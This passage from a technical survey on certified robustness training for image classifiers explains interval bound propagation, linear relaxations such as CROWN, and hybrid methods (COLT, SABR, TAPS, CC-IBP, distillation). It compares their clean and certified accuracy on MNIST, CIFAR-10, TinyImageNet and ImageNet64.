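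The true minimum has also risen, to 0.83, and the slope of the margin has fallen from 1 to 0.79. The network is now easier to verify partly because it responds less to its input. That does no harm here, but a classifier must respond to its input to tell a dog from a cat. IBP weakens these useful responses along with the harmful ones.

Switching neurons off is another way to tighten the bounds. If the upper limit u before a ReLU is at most 0, the neuron is inactive throughout the region and its output interval has zero width. If the lower limit is at least 0, the neuron is active and passes on the full width of its interval. If the interval straddles zero, the neuron is unstable, since it may switch on or off within the region, and its output interval runs from 0 to u. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, observed that almost all neurons are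 unstable at the start of training and that most gradually become active or inactive, with a strong bias towards inactive.

Having few unstable neurons makes verification easier, because a complete verifier only needs to split those. But inactive neurons contribute nothing to classifying the image and block gradients, so if too many are inactive, the network is in effect smaller. This is probably a large part of why IBP lowers clean accuracy so much. The most extreme example in Gowal and colleagues' experiments is ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, clean accuracy was 51.2% with ordinary training, 48.5% with adversarial training and 16.0% with IBP. IBP's certified accuracy was low, at 6.1%, but well above the 0.1% that a constant classifier would get on 1,000 classes.

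Training a network with IBP makes the loose bounds fairly accurate for that network. Gowal and colleagues checked IBP-trained networks with both IBP and an exact solver. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, IBP certified 91.8% of test images and the solver certified 92.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%. IBP can be much less accurate on networks that weren't trained this way, as it was on the toy network before training.

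### What intervals can and cannot verify

Training made the toy network verifiable by changing the function it computes. With a single hidden layer, no choice of weights could have made the original function, 1.5 − |x|, verifiable, however many neurons the layer had.

The output of such a network is a constant plus one term per neuron, and each term either never falls or never rises as x increases. IBP's lower bound evaluates the rising terms at x = −1 and the falling terms at x = 1, where each is lowest. The function rises by 1 between x = −1 and x = 0, so the rising terms must together rise by at least 1. At x = 1, where the function equals 0.5, their sum is therefore at least 1 higher than the sum IBP uses. This makes IBP's bound at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is the bound IBP gives for the original weights.

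A second hidden layer removes the obstacle. The network

m = 0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

computes the same function on [−1, 1]. IBP places the expression inside the outer ReLU between −1 and 1, the ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and the margin comes out between 0.5 and 1.5, which is exact. So whether intervals can verify a property depends on the weights and layers as well as on the function. The repair is also specific to one region. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, IBP still reports a minimum of 0.5, while the true one is 1.

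Baader and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2020, showing that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as precisely as one likes. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a sign that certified training is still far from its theoretical limit. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them.

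### Keeping training stable

An untrained network usually has useless bounds. Shi and colleagues calculated how much the average interval widens from one layer to the next. For a layer with n inputs per neuron and random weights, the factor is n/2 times the average absolute weight, where the half comes from ReLU. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way to set the initial weights, this equals √n/4. A layer with 32,768 inputs then widens the intervals about 45 times, and these factors multiply across layers. Training from such bounds often diverges or gets stuck at a degenerate solution.

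Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by starting at ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the verified loss equals the ordinary one, and slowly raising ε to its target. They also mixed the two losses:

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss),

with κ falling from 1 to ½ during training. Their tests without the gradual increase in ε showed that it was necessary. They also found that a somewhat larger ε in training than in testing helped networks generalise.

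The final κ sets much of the balance between clean and certified accuracy. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained IBP networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Raising the final κ from 0 to ½, which keeps half the weight on the clean loss, increased clean accuracy from 41.6% to 51.0% and reduced certified accuracy from 29.2% to 27.3%. Many developers would presumably accept losing about 2 points of certified accuracy to gain over 9 points of clean accuracy.

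These schedules were long, at up to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues cut the number to 160 with three changes:

- They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This makes the widening factor exactly 1, so the intervals keep their average width from layer to layer.
- They added batch normalisation, which rescales and recentres a layer's outputs, after every layer. It moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, and so counteracts the drift towards inactive neurons.
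- While ε was growing, they added two penalties to the loss. One applies when a layer's average interval is much wider than the input's, and the other when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer. Both fade out as ε reaches its target.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, certified accuracy after 160 epochs was 30.6% without any of the three changes, 33.0% with batch normalisation and 34.4% with all three. Batch normalisation, the least novel of them, gave more than half the improvement. The new initialisation did not help by itself (32.4%), but removing it from the full method lowered certified accuracy by 0.8 points. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, roughly a twentieth of the computation used by the previous best method of this kind.

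### Bounds that remember the input

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already trained networks on provable bounds, using straight lines where IBP uses constants. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, the output is at most

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It is also at least 0 and at least z. These three lines enclose the ReLU in a triangle.

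The advantage of a line is that it still depends on z, and through z on the original input. On the toy network, the upper lines for the two hidden neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel, so the lines add up to 1 for every x, and m is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This is the exact minimum of m, whereas the IBP bound was too low by 1.

Finding the lowest margin within the triangles is a linear program with a variable for every neuron. Solving one for each image and each wrong class at every training step would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a related maximisation problem in which any permitted solution, optimal or not, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They show that the dual has nearly the same form as the backward network that computes gradients. Once its free variables are fixed, one backward pass gives the bound.

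The slow part is finding l and u for the hidden neurons. Wong and Kolter work through the layers in order, treating each neuron as an output and bounding it with the same method. Their method produced an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of over 94% at ε = 0.1. But in Gowal and colleagues' timings, even a later version with a shortcut took 2 minutes per epoch, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP.

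CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, keeps the upper line but chooses the lower line for each neuron to minimize the area between them, using z if u is greater than |l| and 0 otherwise. For a network with L layers of n neurons, it takes about L × n times as much computation as a forward pass, which is too much for training large networks.

Zhang and colleagues found a compromise, CROWN-IBP. It computes the hidden neurons' lower and upper bounds, l and u, with a quick IBP pass, then propagates CROWN's linear bounds backwards from the margins only. The backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class, or ten forward passes on CIFAR-10. They trained on a weighted average of the linear and IBP lower bounds on the margins. In most settings they relied on the linear bound at first and shifted gradually to the IBP bound as ε grew. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds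 is also a valid lower bound, so the training loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss throughout.

On MNIST with ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from Gowal and colleagues' 91.8% to 93.0%. The improvement was much larger on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, from 44.1% to 54.0%, where Zhang and colleagues kept the linear bound throughout training. At larger radii, the linear bound mainly helped in the early phase of training, when IBP's bounds are loosest. This benefit seems to require a long training schedule. In Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch runs at ε = 8/255, a faster variant of CROWN-IBP certified 30.3% of images, while plain IBP certified 33.0%.

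### The puzzle of tight bounds

Tighter bounds are useful for verifying a trained network, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that they are preferred for branch and bound in complete verifiers. One would expect them to be better for training too, since they penalise a network less for errors that no input can cause. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training the same convolutional MNIST network with five kinds of bound at ε = 0.3 and certifying each network with the bound used to train it.

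| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound only | 2.15 | 75.4 | no | no |
| Wong–Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8 | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | no | no |

The tightness score summarises how many images each bound certifies on one ordinarily trained network over a range of radii. The loosest bound gave the best result, and the two tightest gave the worst.

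The hBox row is the most informative because this bound is never looser than IBP. It uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear expressions for all the others. The weights that certify the most images under IBP would certify at least the same images under hBox, so a perfect optimiser would never do worse with hBox. Since hBox came out 3 points behind IBP, the gap must come from how gradient descent searches for weights.

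Jovanović and colleagues blame two features of the loss surface. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. An example is the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0. Once w is above 0, the ReLU input's upper limit is larger than its lower limit in absolute value, so CROWN changes its lower bound on the ReLU from 0 to x + w. The bound on y is then w, which means it drops from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero. The gradient just before the drop is zero, so it doesn't steer the optimiser away.

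CROWN is also looser than IBP here, because the line z goes below zero and a ReLU's output never does. The same weakness probably explains a result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained an MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3. IBP certified 89.3% of the test images. CROWN, usually the much tighter bound, certified 34.7%, and Wong and Kolter's method only 2.2%.

The other feature is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bound is piecewise linear. Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps, but it contains the ratio u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Real networks may not reach that degree, but such functions can have many local optima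 in which gradient descent gets stuck.

### How good is the explanation?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening the interval before every ReLU. The amount of widening moved between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, so narrower teeth added jumps but left the average widening about the same. Certified accuracy fell from 81.8% with one jump per unit to 79.0% with 300 and 57.0% with 1,000. Jumps can therefore do harm by themselves, though it took a great many. A version that always widened the interval by the full amount, and so had no jumps, reached 80.0%. This was lower than with one jump per unit, so tightness matters as well.

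But the two features don't predict the ranking among the tight bounds. The linear bound of CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it beat hBox, which is only discontinuous, on four of the six combinations of data set and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried. On one of them it also beat IBP, by 41.1% to 40.4%. They also built modified bounds to repair one feature or the other, but the repairs tended to damage something else, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP.

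Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that linear bounds constrain the network too much at large radii. When they trained a small MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank slightly once ε passed about 0.2, and verification began to fail more often. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. They observed this in one small network, and the other explanation also fits, since a poor search could end at small weights too.

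### Smoothing the loss surface

If jumps and local optima are the problem, blurring the loss surface should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + δ), with δ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

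Under a mild condition on how fast L grows, the averaged loss provably has no jumps, is differentiable everywhere, and has less sharp local optima. A σ that is too small leaves the bad optima in place, and one that is too large flattens the good ones.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. PGPE draws random changes δ to the weights θ, compares the loss at θ + δ and θ − δ, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It needs no gradients, so it works even with bounds that cannot be differentiated. RGS averages the ordinary gradient at a few randomly shifted points. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE but has weaker theoretical support, because gradients don't capture jumps in the loss, even when averaged.

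The table shows certified accuracy for a very small network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. Balauca and colleagues ran the same complete verifier on every version, so no training bound had an advantage in testing.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, ordinary gradient | 91.2 | 77.2 | 37.7 | 25.7 |
| CROWN, ordinary gradient | 90.0 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 23.0 |
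| IBP, PGPE | 87.0 | 74.0 | 34.1 | 21.8 |
| CROWN, PGPE | 91.5 | 74.3 | 39.0 | 22.2 |

IBP beats CROWN in every column when both are trained with ordinary gradients. Switching both to PGPE reverses the result, as the explanation predicts. But PGPE is a crude optimiser that worsens IBP's results by 3.2 to 4.2 points in each column, so it is fairer to compare CROWN trained with PGPE to IBP trained with ordinary gradients. In that comparison, CROWN is slightly ahead at the small radii and clearly behind at the large ones.

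On a larger network, with 281,000 weights, and ε = 2/255, the results were 45.4% for IBP, 53.2% for CROWN with ordinary gradients and 54.9% for CROWN with RGS. Most of CROWN's lead over IBP therefore didn't depend on smoothing. CROWN-IBP's success at the same radius also suggests that tighter bounds can help without it. At small radii, then, it seems too strong to say that tighter bounds consistently train worse than IBP, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) do in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, because the errors in loose bounds can grow exponentially with depth.

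At ε = 8/255, the larger network reached 29.1% with IBP and 25.3% with CROWN and RGS. Starting CROWN and RGS from the IBP-trained weights raised the second result to 29.3%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large region leaves too many neurons unstable, and that the network becomes verifiable only if training constrains it about as strongly as IBP does.

The other obstacle is computation. PGPE needed about 300 GPU hours to train an MNIST network with about 5,000 weights. RGS only doubles the computation in a training step, but CROWN itself still requires too much computation for the 17-million-weight network on which researchers usually compare methods. The leading methods therefore keep IBP's bounds, which are quick to compute, and combine them with attacks to try to recover clean accuracy.

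## Combining attacks and bounds in one loss

IBP produces networks that are easy to verify but lose much of their accuracy. Adversarial training keeps more accuracy, but verifiers can rarely prove anything about the resulting networks. Since 2020, the leading methods have therefore attacked each training image and also computed bounds for it, combining the two in a loss that usually lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss. The methods differ mainly in how they do this.

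### Where the guarantee comes from

A loss of this kind can be lower than the worst-case loss, so it isn't a sound bound. Certified training can still use it, because even a sound training loss gives no guarantee for new images. The guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the finished network. The verifier's proofs are valid however the network was trained, though an unsound loss may produce a network on which fewer proofs succeed.

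Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that these networks can be harder to certify than IBP-trained ones. Only recent progress in verifiers has made certifying them practical. The original toy network, with margin m = 1.5 − |x|, shows why a better verifier helps. IBP can prove only m ≥ −0.5, so IBP training has to change the network. A complete verifier proves m ≥ 0.5 after one split, so a developer with such a verifier can leave the network unchanged.

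De Palma and colleagues checked the same networks with verifiers of different strength. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images certified for two networks trained with CC-IBP, one of the losses explained below.

| Verifier | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Better of CROWN and IBP | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Branch and bound, up to 30 minutes per image | 63.8 | 35.3 |

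At the small radius, IBP proves nothing, even though its bounds were part of the training loss. At the large radius, branch and bound adds little, so training still has to make the network simple enough to verify with interval bounds.

### COLT: attacks inside the relaxation

Balunović and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced one of the first methods of this kind, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). Both had also worked on DL2. In COLT, the attack searches among the values that a verifier considers possible at some layer inside the network, instead of among images. Training goes through the network one layer at a time:

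1. Train the whole network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Freeze the first layer. For each image, compute a zonotope that contains everything this layer can output for the input region.
3. Attack inside the zonotope, looking for the point at which the remaining layers have the highest loss, and train those layers on it.
4. Freeze the next layer and repeat steps 2 and 3 further into the network.

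The points found in step 3 are latent adversarial examples. Some of them don't correspond to any image, because the zonotope is larger than the true set of outputs. Training on them is still useful, since a verifier that uses the same zonotope cannot rule them out.

A zonotope describes each value as a linear expression in shared unknowns, so it keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that a box loses. On the toy network, the x terms cancel as they did in Wong and Kolter's bounds, so the sum of the two hidden values lies between 0 and 1. The lowest margin an attack inside this zonotope can reach is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

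On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, COLT reached a clean accuracy of 78.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method. At ε = 8/255 its certified accuracy was 27.5%, well below the 35.0% of Shi and colleagues' version of IBP. COLT is also slow. Training at ε = 2/255 took about 39 hours, and certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to the notes accompanying Balunović and Vechev's code.

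### SABR: bounds on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, returned to plain intervals but applied them to only part of the input region. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), has one main setting, λ, which is the size of the small box relative to the whole region. For each image:

1. Run PGD over the whole region and keep the point with the highest loss.
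2. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε.
3. Move the point, if necessary, until it is within ε − τ of the original image, so that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the region.
4. Pass this box through the network with IBP and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting bounds.

With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP.

On the toy network with λ = 0.25, the attack finds x = 1, step 3 moves the centre to 0.75, and the box is [0.5, 1]. The second neuron, ReLU(−x), is zero throughout the box and the first neuron is at most 1, so IBP gives m ≥ 0.5. This bound is exact, whereas the IBP bound on the whole region was too low by 1. With λ = 0.75, the box is [−0.5, 1], both neurons can be active, and the bound falls to 0.

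However, if the attack gets stuck at x = 0, the small box is [−0.25, 0.25]. IBP then gives m ≥ 1 and a loss of 0.31, although the worst-case loss is 0.47. The box excludes every input that could cause the higher loss, so the SABR loss is not sound.

Small boxes help more than their size alone would suggest. A linear layer widens every box by the same factor, usually between 10 and 100 in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured, but the effect of a ReLU layer depends on the box's width. When the box is very narrow, almost no neuron is unstable, so the average width is multiplied by the share of active neurons, which is under half in trained networks. When it is very wide, almost every neuron is unstable and the average width only halves. Müller and colleagues prove that if the centres of the intervals tend to be negative, the average width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally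 with the width before it. A box a tenth as wide therefore comes out less than a tenth as wide, and this advantage compounds over the layers.

### TAPS: bounds first, then an attack

TAPS, from Mao and colleagues, splits the network instead of the input region. IBP passes the whole region through the first layers to get a box that contains all possible values at the split. PGD then searches this box for the values that cause the highest loss after the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the range of values the first part can produce, and PGD underestimates the worst loss the second part can produce from that box, so the two errors partly cancel.

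TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class and combines the results in one cross-entropy loss, just as the verified loss combines its bounds. A single attack on the cross-entropy can end at a point the network classifies correctly even when the network misclassifies another point in the box.

How much the errors cancel depends on what comes after the split. If we split the toy network after its hidden layer, both hidden values lie in [0, 1], and the attack finds the corner where both equal 1. The margin there is −0.5, the same as with IBP, because only a linear layer is left and intervals are exact for a linear layer applied to a box. The attack therefore has no error to cancel. COLT's zonotope does better here because it excludes that corner.

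COLT keeps the early layers frozen, so an attack further on cannot change them. TAPS trains both parts together, which requires a gradient from the attacked point back to the limits of the box. No true gradient exists, because PGD is a search, so Mao and colleagues define a substitute that they call a gradient connector. Suppose a value at the split has limits l and u, and the attack ends at z. The connector sets the slope of z with respect to l to

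max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (c(u − l))),

and treats u in the same way from the other end, usually with c = 0.5. If the box runs from 0 to 1 and the attack ends at 0.1, the lower limit gets a slope of 0.8 and the upper limit gets none. An attack that ends exactly in the middle moves neither limit. Simply giving the lower limit a slope of 1 when z = l and 0 otherwise would leave most gradients at zero and make them jump when z moves slightly off the edge.

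Finally, TAPS multiplies its loss by the ordinary IBP loss. As with DL2's "or", the product rule weights the gradient of each factor by the value of the other. The IBP loss is always at least as large as the TAPS loss, so the TAPS gradient gets at least as much weight as the IBP gradient, and far more on images where IBP's bounds are very loose.

On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. Mao and colleagues also combined the two methods in STAPS, which starts TAPS from SABR's small box. The extra precision makes training slower. In the training times that De Palma and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, STAPS took about 39 hours and their own simpler method took about 5, though on different hardware.

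### Expressive losses

COLT, SABR and TAPS all aim to estimate the worst-case loss more closely. De Palma and colleagues argue that another property matters more, namely that a developer can move the loss smoothly from the adversarial loss to the verified loss by changing one number. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if:

- for every α from 0 to 1, L_α lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss;
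- L_α is continuous in α and increases with it;
- L_0 is the adversarial loss and L_1 is the verified loss.

SABR satisfies the definition with α = λ. To test whether the details of SABR matter, De Palma and colleagues built three much simpler expressive losses. Each needs one attack on the image and one IBP pass over the whole region.

- **CC-IBP** mixes the margins. For each wrong class, it takes (1 − α) times the logit difference at the attacked image plus α times IBP's lower bound, and computes the cross-entropy from the results.
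- **MTL-IBP** mixes the losses: (1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (verified loss).
- **Exp-IBP** mixes their logarithms, which gives (adversarial loss)^(1−α) · (verified loss)^α.

On the toy network, the attack finds m = 0.5 and IBP's bound is −0.5, so the adversarial loss is 0.474 and the verified loss is 0.974. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP uses a margin of 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.513. MTL-IBP gives 0.524 and Exp-IBP gives 0.509. At the same α, MTL-IBP's loss is always at least as high as CC-IBP's, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, and at least as high as Exp-IBP's, because a weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

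All three values are above the worst-case loss here only because the attack succeeded. If the attack had stayed at x = 0, the adversarial loss would have been 0.201 and the MTL-IBP loss would have been 0.279, below the true worst-case loss of 0.474.

The role of α is easiest to see with the adjustable weights from the previous section, where the margin was c − v₁ReLU(w₁x) − v₂ReLU(−w₂x). At x = 1 the margin is c − v₁w₁, and IBP's bound is c − v₁w₁ − v₂w₂. CC-IBP therefore trains on

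c − v₁w₁ − αv₂w₂.

The first neuron, which is active at the worst input, has its full effect, while the effect of the second, which only IBP includes, is scaled by α. A small α therefore still encourages a network that is easier to bound, but distorts it much less than IBP does.

Fan and Li had already proposed a framework for combining the two losses in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020). As a baseline, they used the MTL-IBP loss with α fixed at 0.5 and trained layer by layer, as COLT does. At ε = 8/255, this baseline certified 26.2% of CIFAR-10 images with IBP. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6% with the same loss and α. They attribute the improvement to dropping the layer-by-layer scheme and using Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties.

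### How much weight the bounds need

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks over a range of α, the weight on the bounds, and tested them on the first 1,000 test images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Certified accuracy under branch and bound often rose at first, because the verifier ran out of time on fewer images, and then fell, because the network made more mistakes.

At ε = 2/255, CC-IBP did best near α = 0.01 and MTL-IBP between 0.001 and 0.01. Exp-IBP needed a value very close to 0.1 and did much worse on either side. At ε = 8/255, all three did best near 0.5. This difference matches the verifier results above. The loss needs only a small IBP weight when branch and bound can close most of the gap after training, but it needs a larger one at larger radii, where training has to close more of the gap itself.

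The attack matters most at the small radius. Replacing the attacked image in CC-IBP with the original one cut certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 from 63.8% to 38.8%, even with a larger α to make verification easier. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy fell only from 35.3% to 33.2%, and clean accuracy rose by 4 points. The attack need not be strong. At the small radius, a single-step attack gave 62.9% certified accuracy, compared with 63.8% for eight steps, and at the large radius it did slightly better than eight steps.

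### Does a closer estimate train a better network?

SABR and TAPS rest on the idea that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss leads to a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set. They approximated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference. For each method, they picked two values of α: the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss, and the one whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss. They retrained with each value on the full training set. The table gives clean and certified test accuracy in per cent.

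| Radius | Method | α with lowest total loss | α with closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01: 79.95 / 63.70 | 0.003: 81.93 / 61.12 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.007: 79.26 / 63.33 | 0.003: 79.86 / 62.43 |
| | SABR | 0.01: 79.69 / 63.33 | 0.003: 81.48 / 60.01 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5: 53.62 / 35.11 | 0.7: 51.45 / 35.29 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.3: 57.15 / 33.84 | 0.3: 57.15 / 33.84 |
| | SABR | 0.4: 57.23 / 33.47 | 0.7: 51.95 / 35.01 |

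At ε = 2/255, using the closest estimate of the worst-case loss lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points, and the better networks came from losses that were too high. This is good evidence against the idea that the closest estimate trains the best network, because the branch-and-bound loss is never below the worst-case loss, so any training loss above it is an overestimate. A plausible reason is that an accurate estimate reflects how robust the network is but not how hard that robustness will be to prove, and some overestimation pushes training toward networks that are easier to verify.

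The results at ε = 8/255 are less clear. For CC-IBP and SABR, the closest estimate gave the higher certified accuracy and did worse only on the sum of clean and certified accuracy, which weights the two equally. The reference value may also be much too high at this radius, so the loss closest to it may not be closest to the true worst case.

The experiments at ε = 2/255 also weaken the original explanation for SABR's success, which was that its small box finds the part of the region containing the worst input. De Palma and colleagues attacked over a radius of 4.2/255, so the box could lie well outside the region they wanted to certify. SABR still did about as well as CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, and slightly better than its own paper reported. Its success therefore probably comes more from the adjustable balance than from where the box is placed.

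### Results up to ImageNet

The next table gives clean and certified accuracy for the methods in this section. De Palma and colleagues collected most of the figures, and "SABR, retuned" is their own training of SABR. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs. ImageNet64 has 1,000 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, and Gowal and colleagues tested IBP on it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
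|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.1 / 56.2 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.4 / 19.9 | 16.0 / 6.1 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | – | – |
| SABR | 79.9 / 63.3 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 29.0 / 21.4 | – |
| STAPS | 79.8 / 63.0 | 52.8 / 34.7 | 29.0 / 22.2 | – |
| SABR, retuned | 79.7 / 63.3 | 57.2 / 33.5 | 38.7 / 25.9 | 20.3 / 12.4 |
| CC-IBP | 80.1 / 63.8 | 53.7 / 35.3 | 38.6 / 26.4 | 19.6 / 11.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 | 20.2 / 12.1 |
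| Exp-IBP | 80.6 / 61.7 | 54.0 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 26.2 | 22.7 / 13.3 |

The two SABR rows are the most informative. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.4 on TinyImageNet. De Palma and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 and strengthened a penalty on large weights. These changes raised clean accuracy by almost 10 points and certified accuracy by more than 4, so that SABR performed about as well as the simple mixtures. Most of the progress on this data set therefore came from better tuning rather than a better way of combining attacks and bounds.

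The scores are somewhat optimistic because De Palma and colleagues chose their settings using the same images they reported results on, as is common in this field. Several of the older results also come from wider networks. The next section covers a fairer comparison, a shared benchmark that trains all the methods under the same conditions.

Exp-IBP more than doubled certified accuracy on ImageNet64, from IBP's 6.1% to 13.3%. Its lead over the other mixtures means little, because verification took so much computation that De Palma and colleagues tried it only on networks with α of at least 0.05. This restriction hurt Exp-IBP less than MTL-IBP, since Exp-IBP has a lower loss at the same α. They suspected that smaller values would do better, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, by De Palma alone, later supported this. With α = 0.005 and one wider layer, CC-IBP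 averaged 26.4% clean and 13.6% certified accuracy over six runs.

### Learning from a teacher that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks remain more accurate than certified ones. Two papers from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. A verifier can prove little or nothing about the teacher, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, because the verifier checks only the student.

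CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the two networks' features, the values that go into the last layer. The teacher's features come from the original image. For the student, CC-Dist mixes the features at the attacked image with IBP's bounds on the features over the whole region, using the same α as CC-IBP, to get an interval for each feature. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the interval, summed over all features, and is added to the CC-IBP loss. To reduce it, the student has to match the teacher and keep its intervals narrow.

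The table gives averages over six runs for CC-IBP and CC-Dist, and the clean accuracy of one teacher.

| Data set | Clean: CC-IBP | Clean: CC-Dist | Clean: teacher | Certified: CC-IBP | Certified: CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 88.23 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 78.16 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 47.18 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
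| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 40.30 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

All the gains are statistically significant except the one in certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, but they are modest compared with the gap that remains. Distillation closed over 40% of the gap in clean accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher on TinyImageNet, but less than 5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training, including the teacher's, took about 17% longer than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 70% longer on TinyImageNet.

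A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, switching to a stronger architecture raised the teacher's clean accuracy from 47.2% to 50.9%, but its student was worse on both measures. The stronger teacher trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger teachers could work.

Melis and colleagues use a simpler loss in AD-CERT:

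(1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at the original image, student's at the attacked image) + α · (verified loss).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the cross-entropy, so training keeps increasing the margin. With a teacher that gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, the first term is lowest when the two logits differ by log 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother. The first term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss.

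In the published results, AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist but lower clean accuracy. It certifies 65.1% of images against 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 35.8% against 35.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and 28.2% against 27.9% on TinyImageNet. Its clean accuracy is lower by 2.3, 1.4 and 3.7 points, respectively. The difference in certified accuracy at 8/255 is smaller than the uncertainty in CC-Dist's average, so it is hard to call either method better.

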